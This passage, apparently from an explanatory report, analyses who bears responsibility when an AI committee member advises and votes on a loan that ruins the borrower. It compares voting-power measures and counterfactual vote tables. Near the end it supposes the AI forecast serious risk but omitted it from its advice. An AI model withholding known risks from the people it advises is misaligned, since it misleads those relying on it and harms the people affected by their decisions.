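Where the law doesn't settle who is responsible, responsibility should follow what each party could have done differently. The developer should answer for faults in the model that it knew about or should have found. The deployer should answer for giving the AI a seat in the group, for the instructions and data it supplied, and for letting the AI act without enough supervision. Members who relied on the AI should answer for their own votes and for whether they had good reason to trust it. Beckers mentions that a captain is responsible for everything that happens on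 the ship, whether or not the captain caused it. The deployer is the obvious party to take the captain's role, because it can answer for the AI even when nobody can identify what went wrong.

### A harmful loan approved by four votes to one

In this hypothetical incident, the committee of four people and an AI approves a loan that ruins the borrower. A, B, C and the AI vote yes and D votes no. Before the vote, the AI advised A and B to approve the loan. The measures based on the rule and the votes give:

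| Measure | AI | A, B and C, each | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose–Banzhaf | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Vote critical | no | no | no |
| Chockler–Halpern | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Felsenthal–Machover | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0 |
| Braham–van Hees | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

None of these figures distinguishes the AI from A, B and C, because none takes the advice into account. Now suppose the committee recorded provisional votes before the AI gave its advice. A had intended to vote no, and B had intended to vote yes. If the advice is what changed A's mind, the results would have been:

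| What the AI does | Result |
|---|---|
| Advises approval and votes yes | 4–1, passes |
| Advises approval but votes no | 3–2, passes |
| Gives no advice but votes yes | 3–2, passes |
| Gives no advice and votes no | 2–3, fails |

The AI's overall involvement was decisive, because the loan would have failed if the AI had neither voted nor advised. An investigator who examined only the vote, or only the advice, would conclude that it made no difference.

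Without the provisional votes, the investigator could only estimate this. If A and B each follow the AI's advice half the time and otherwise flip a coin, each was following it in this vote with probability 2/3. Reversing the AI's advice and vote together would then have stopped the loan with probability 8/9. Reversing the advice alone would have stopped it with probability 4/9, and reversing the vote alone would not have stopped it.

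Without the AI, the four people would have split 2–2 and rejected the loan, so the harm was avoidable in Qi and colleagues' terms. That points to the AI and to whoever allowed it to advise and vote without referring doubtful loans to someone else. On Beckers's definition, the AI is also responsible if it thought there was some risk of ruin. Its saved forecast would help show whether it did.

This case has a void only if A, B and C were all justifiably certain that the loan was safe, because each helped to cause the approval and could have voted no. The investigator should ask A what the AI said and whether A checked it, while D has nothing to explain. B and C would have supported the loan without any advice, so they have less reason to blame the AI.

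Without evidence of unequal fault, the three people and the organisation could each pay a quarter of the compensation, with the organisation covering the AI's share. That division doesn't account for the AI's influence on A, which is a reason for the organisation to pay more. If the AI forecast a serious risk but left it out of its advice, the developer should explain why. If it missed the risk because the organisation gave it outdated accounts, the organisation should pay for that mistake.
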